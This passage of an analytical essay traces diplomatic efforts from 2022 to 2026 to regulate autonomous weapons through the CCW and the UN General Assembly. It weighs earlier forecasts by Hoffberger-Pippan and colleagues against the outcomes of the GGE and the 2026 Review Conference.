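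The German government was not ready to move the talks out of the CCW. That July, Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* criticised Germany, Norway and the Netherlands for claiming that the convention was the only "appropriate forum". Human Rights Watch pointed out that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. It added that states could negotiate elsewhere while continuing to talk in Geneva.

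### A treaty without the major powers

The three authors thought any General Assembly resolution on AWS needed the support of all the major powers for regulation to be credible and lasting. They thought China might refuse to vote for a text that Russia opposed. Human Rights Watch argued that willing states should write a treaty without waiting for the rest. It recommended that they agree on the goal in advance, decide by vote, set a deadline and let civil society take part.

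Its main evidence comes from treaties on two weapons that the CCW had failed to regulate adequately. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to write a landmine ban, and 121 states signed one 14 months later. By 2022 the treaty had 164 parties, more than the CCW, and had led to the destruction of over 55 million mines. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference refused to negotiate on them. More than half of the countries that stockpiled the weapons joined the negotiations, which took 15 months. By 2022 the treaty's 110 parties had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stockpiles, and Human Rights Watch knew of no party that had used cluster munitions since the treaty's adoption.

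China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020), Lorenz Rubner cited cluster munitions to argue that a ban without the main military powers does little to change their behaviour. Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine while the GGE met in March 2022. Human Rights Watch replied that a treaty also stigmatises a weapon among states that have not joined, and that some of them were phasing out their cluster munitions. The stigma did not stop Lithuania from leaving the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, or Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland from giving notice that year that they were leaving the landmine treaty. They cited the threat from Russia. Those departures support the Comment's point about lasting rules, since a government is less willing to give up a weapon that a hostile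 neighbour keeps.

Both precedents are also harder to apply to AWS. A government can count its landmines and destroy them in front of inspectors, but it can't do the same with autonomy, which may be only a software setting on a drone it is allowed to own. If Sauer is right about substitutes, governments would also find autonomy harder to give up.

But if credible rules need every major power, as the Comment's own standard requires, and nobody can work with Russia, then moving the talks to another forum cannot produce credible rules either. The authors admitted that none of their alternatives guaranteed success. NATO and the EU could at least prepare a common position for a time when Russia might negotiate again. A vote-based process could have produced a treaty much sooner, although Rubner had warned that none of the states willing to join one had the intention or the ability to build autonomous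 weapons.

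## 2023 to 2026: her later work, and how the forecasts fared

In April 2023, a month before a GGE session, Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs published *Taming the Lions* on the international law blog Opinio Juris. In it they turned from governments to the companies that build the weapons, and complained that the GGE had never dealt adequately with industry. They thought it "rather improbable" that all CCW parties would agree on a protocol, and far more likely that some states would begin a separate treaty process without the major military powers.

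### What the companies could do

Their main tool is the national weapons review that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires. Opponents of a treaty also favoured reviews. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted non-binding standards centred on them. A government can also review a weapon without needing agreement from other states in Geneva.

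Companies matter because the duty to review begins while a weapon is still under study or development, and private firms do much of that work. For the jammed drone that searches for radar sites, one firm might write the software that matches sensor readings to stored profiles, and another might build it into the airframe. Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs thought it short-sighted to examine only the finished drone. They relied on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, to argue that software meant for a weapon is a "means of warfare" and needs its own review, while software for police equipment would not.

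They saw a gap in legal review when a company develops a drone without government money. Some lawyers think such a drone is not subject to review during development, and the company might then export it to a country that does not review it properly either. To close this gap, they wanted states to read Article 36 together with their own export controls and their duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, so that the exporting government would have to take some responsibility.

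Another problem is that machine-learning software may keep changing after delivery. The authors asked the GGE to agree on mandatory reviews after deployment, which could be narrower than the original review. With help from the company that wrote the algorithm, officials would check how it had changed and start a full review only if the changes were substantial. The Netherlands and the United States already carried out some reviews of this kind.

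These are useful proposals for governments that already take reviews seriously. But making a review mandatory for every CCW party requires consensus, like any other rule. Reviewers also apply the law as their own government interprets it. If two governments disagree about whether someone must be able to call the drone back, one can approve it and the other reject it, however much the manufacturer tells them about the software.

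Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs also considered how a treaty, or the lack of any agreement, would affect companies. A treaty would probably require its members to pass laws with criminal penalties or a right to sue. Companies elsewhere would face looser rules, which could distort the market, but Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs did not think this should deter the treaty's supporters. If governments agreed on nothing, companies could set voluntary standards, perhaps adapted from NATO's 2021 principles on AI, and commit to sharing data with customers. Their example was the forum attached to the German, French and Spanish combat air project, where industry, researchers and civil society discuss responsible use. The forum is weak evidence for self-regulation, because a company that takes part in such discussions might still agree if an air force asked for more autonomy.

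Hoffberger-Pippan returned to weapons reviews in her part of the 2025 study with Reinhold and others. Before that, on 25 June 2024, she and Andreas Bilgeri of the Austrian foreign ministry discussed routes to regulation at an online event. The organiser's notice, CAIML's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), mentions the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly in particular. When she and her colleagues assessed forums in 2022, they did not include the Council, where Christof Heyns had raised the subject in 2013. The Council decides by majority and can examine how these weapons affect the right to life, but it does not negotiate arms treaties. According to the notice, Russia was mostly to blame for the lack of progress in Geneva, but no author is named, so that judgment may not be Hoffberger-Pippan's.

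### The GGE after July 2022

In their SWP Comment of July 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler thought it very likely that the GGE would be declared a failure after that month's session. Their forecast was reasonable, since the group had lost two days in March, but it was wrong. On 29 July the group adopted a report that mostly restated existing law, such as the rule that a state is responsible for its unlawful acts involving these weapons. According to the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2023), the CCW parties decided at their meeting of 16 to 18 November that the group should continue.

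The GGE met again in March and May 2023 and got slightly further. In its May report, the group ruled out using autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It also asked states to limit, where necessary, the types of target and the duration and area of the operation. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group had until the Review Conference at the end of 2026 to do this.

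In 2021 the United States had worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. The phrase after it removed that implication, and the Dutch representative who later explained the mandate to other delegations called it "a carefully crafted formula" (the speech is in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). Governments that wanted a treaty could now work on its contents without the others conceding anything about its legal force. Both sides therefore had a reason to continue the GGE, which the forecast of failure did not take into account.

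### The General Assembly votes, and sends the work back

The Comment's advice to prepare for a debate in the First Committee was well timed. On 1 November 2023 the committee adopted the first resolution on AWS by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full General Assembly followed on 22 December, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against the resolution both times and China abstained both times. (CAIML gives the committee's 164 as the Assembly's figure.)

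The committee vote confirmed that an objecting state cannot block a resolution there, contrary to what the Comment had claimed. The Comment was more accurate about China, which it had suggested might refuse to support a text that Russia opposed. China abstained, though it may have had its own reasons.

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that a second resolution, adopted on 2 December 2024, provided for informal talks in New York in 2025, open to governments and non-governmental organisations. According to AlgeriaTech, this resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against.

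In November 2025, 156 states supported a third resolution, which called on the CCW parties to complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025). On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5 to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". China was again among the states that abstained, of which there were 9. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

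The General Assembly acted, but it did not take over the negotiations as it had for the nuclear ban treaty. The resolutions of 2025 and 2026 asked the CCW to do the work, and any of the five opponents that belonged to the convention could block it there. The United States, which had voted for the 2023 resolution, had become an opponent.

Some of the 163 governments that voted for the resolution may not want a treaty. The resolution called for negotiations on an "instrument", which could be non-binding, and a vote in New York does not commit a government to accept the result.

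### The text of September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, drafted the elements as a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The December 2025 version was provisional, and the GGE recorded in it that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

Support for the draft grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were more than 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

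The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), however, reports that the session ran into the early hours of the next day and that the report was "significantly watered down". The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on it, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated the figure, but 128 is the total number of parties to the convention, and not all of them were necessarily present.

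A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), gives the most detailed account of the text. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to attack it.

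States should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should put appropriate limits on an operation's scale, duration, area and types of target, and make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much.

The drone sent against radar sites fits this description if its attack could kill someone. The text would probably permit its use, because the commander has limited the search and the words "where feasible" seem to allow for a drone that can't be switched off once the link is lost. After three years of drafting, the GGE had a text that covered this case, but it had not decided how much control the commander needs.

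The ICRC made a similar complaint in a Review Conference paper that 日本時事新聞 summarises. It said the GGE had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law but had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict. The ICRC particularly wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The final text left out the second ban, despite broad support for it.

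Neither the United States nor Russia wanted to turn the elements into a treaty. Løvold reports that both preferred open-ended "discussions" to negotiations, and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol.

### What the Review Conference decided

The parties came to Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several competing plans. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year and argued for addressing the remaining disputes in the negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating for two years.

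The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to write it. It argued that governments could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also thought that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
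|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The parties reached their decision in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, although 日本時事新聞 dates it to the 20th, the conference's last scheduled day. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said they had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

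According to 日本時事新聞, the final document directs the GGE to write the instrument by consensus. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons, and ways to put them into practice. The group must also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. In its 2028 report, it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

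The group now has to write the instrument itself, not just its elements, which is real progress, although the 2021 mandate had already used the word "elaborate". It has only 20 days of meetings to do this; Schialer had proposed 30. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and campaigners called the decision watered down.

The conference again ran into procedural trouble and never adopted its agenda or its rules of procedure. The official record does not list the states that objected. Russia had blocked the agenda of the GGE in March 2022 and, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), the rules of procedure at the parties' annual meeting in November 2024. The 2026 dispute resembles those cases, but the resemblance is not enough to conclude that Russia was responsible.

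The Comment's central forecast was that the GGE could not regulate AWS because Russia would not cooperate. It has held on the most important point, since there are still no binding rules. But it was too pessimistic about agreement short of a treaty. Russia let the group adopt reports in 2022, 2023 and 2026, and accepted two new mandates. Each time, the text either restated existing law or left its legal force to be decided later, so Russia gave up little by agreeing.

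They also put too much weight on one country. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States and Israel as well as Russia. Even if Russia had dropped its objections in November, the American proposal for a non-binding document would still have been an obstacle to a protocol. The United States could have let others write one and then declined to join. Its reluctance to do so suggests it expected a protocol to put pressure on states that stayed out as well as those that joined.

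As Hoffberger-Pippan and Vohs forecast in 2023, the CCW parties have not agreed on a protocol, though the 2028 report could still recommend one. But the separate treaty process they considered far more likely had not begun by the time of the conference. Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, which would be natural founders of such a process, were still asking the CCW for a mandate that November.

### Germany's choices

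The Comment had urged Germany to adopt a national position based on the French distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. Germany moved in that direction almost at once, when it joined France and five other European states in July 2022 in proposing to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

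Germany kept working through such groups. UNODA's list of papers for the 2025 sessions shows that it signed one with ten other European states, including France, and another with a group that included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It did not sign the paper that the United States submitted with ten allies. In 2026 it was not among the five states that opposed the October resolution or the seven that asked for a protocol within a year.

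This fits the advice to settle differences with partners before speaking in larger forums. The authors had also hoped that the EU would set standards as a united bloc, but Austria, Belgium and Ireland signed the seven-state proposal without Germany or France. The Comment had recommended that Germany drop the word "lethal" from its position. Four years later the word was still in the GGE's title, and the elements that Germany and the other parties endorsed in November cover only weapons that can cause death.
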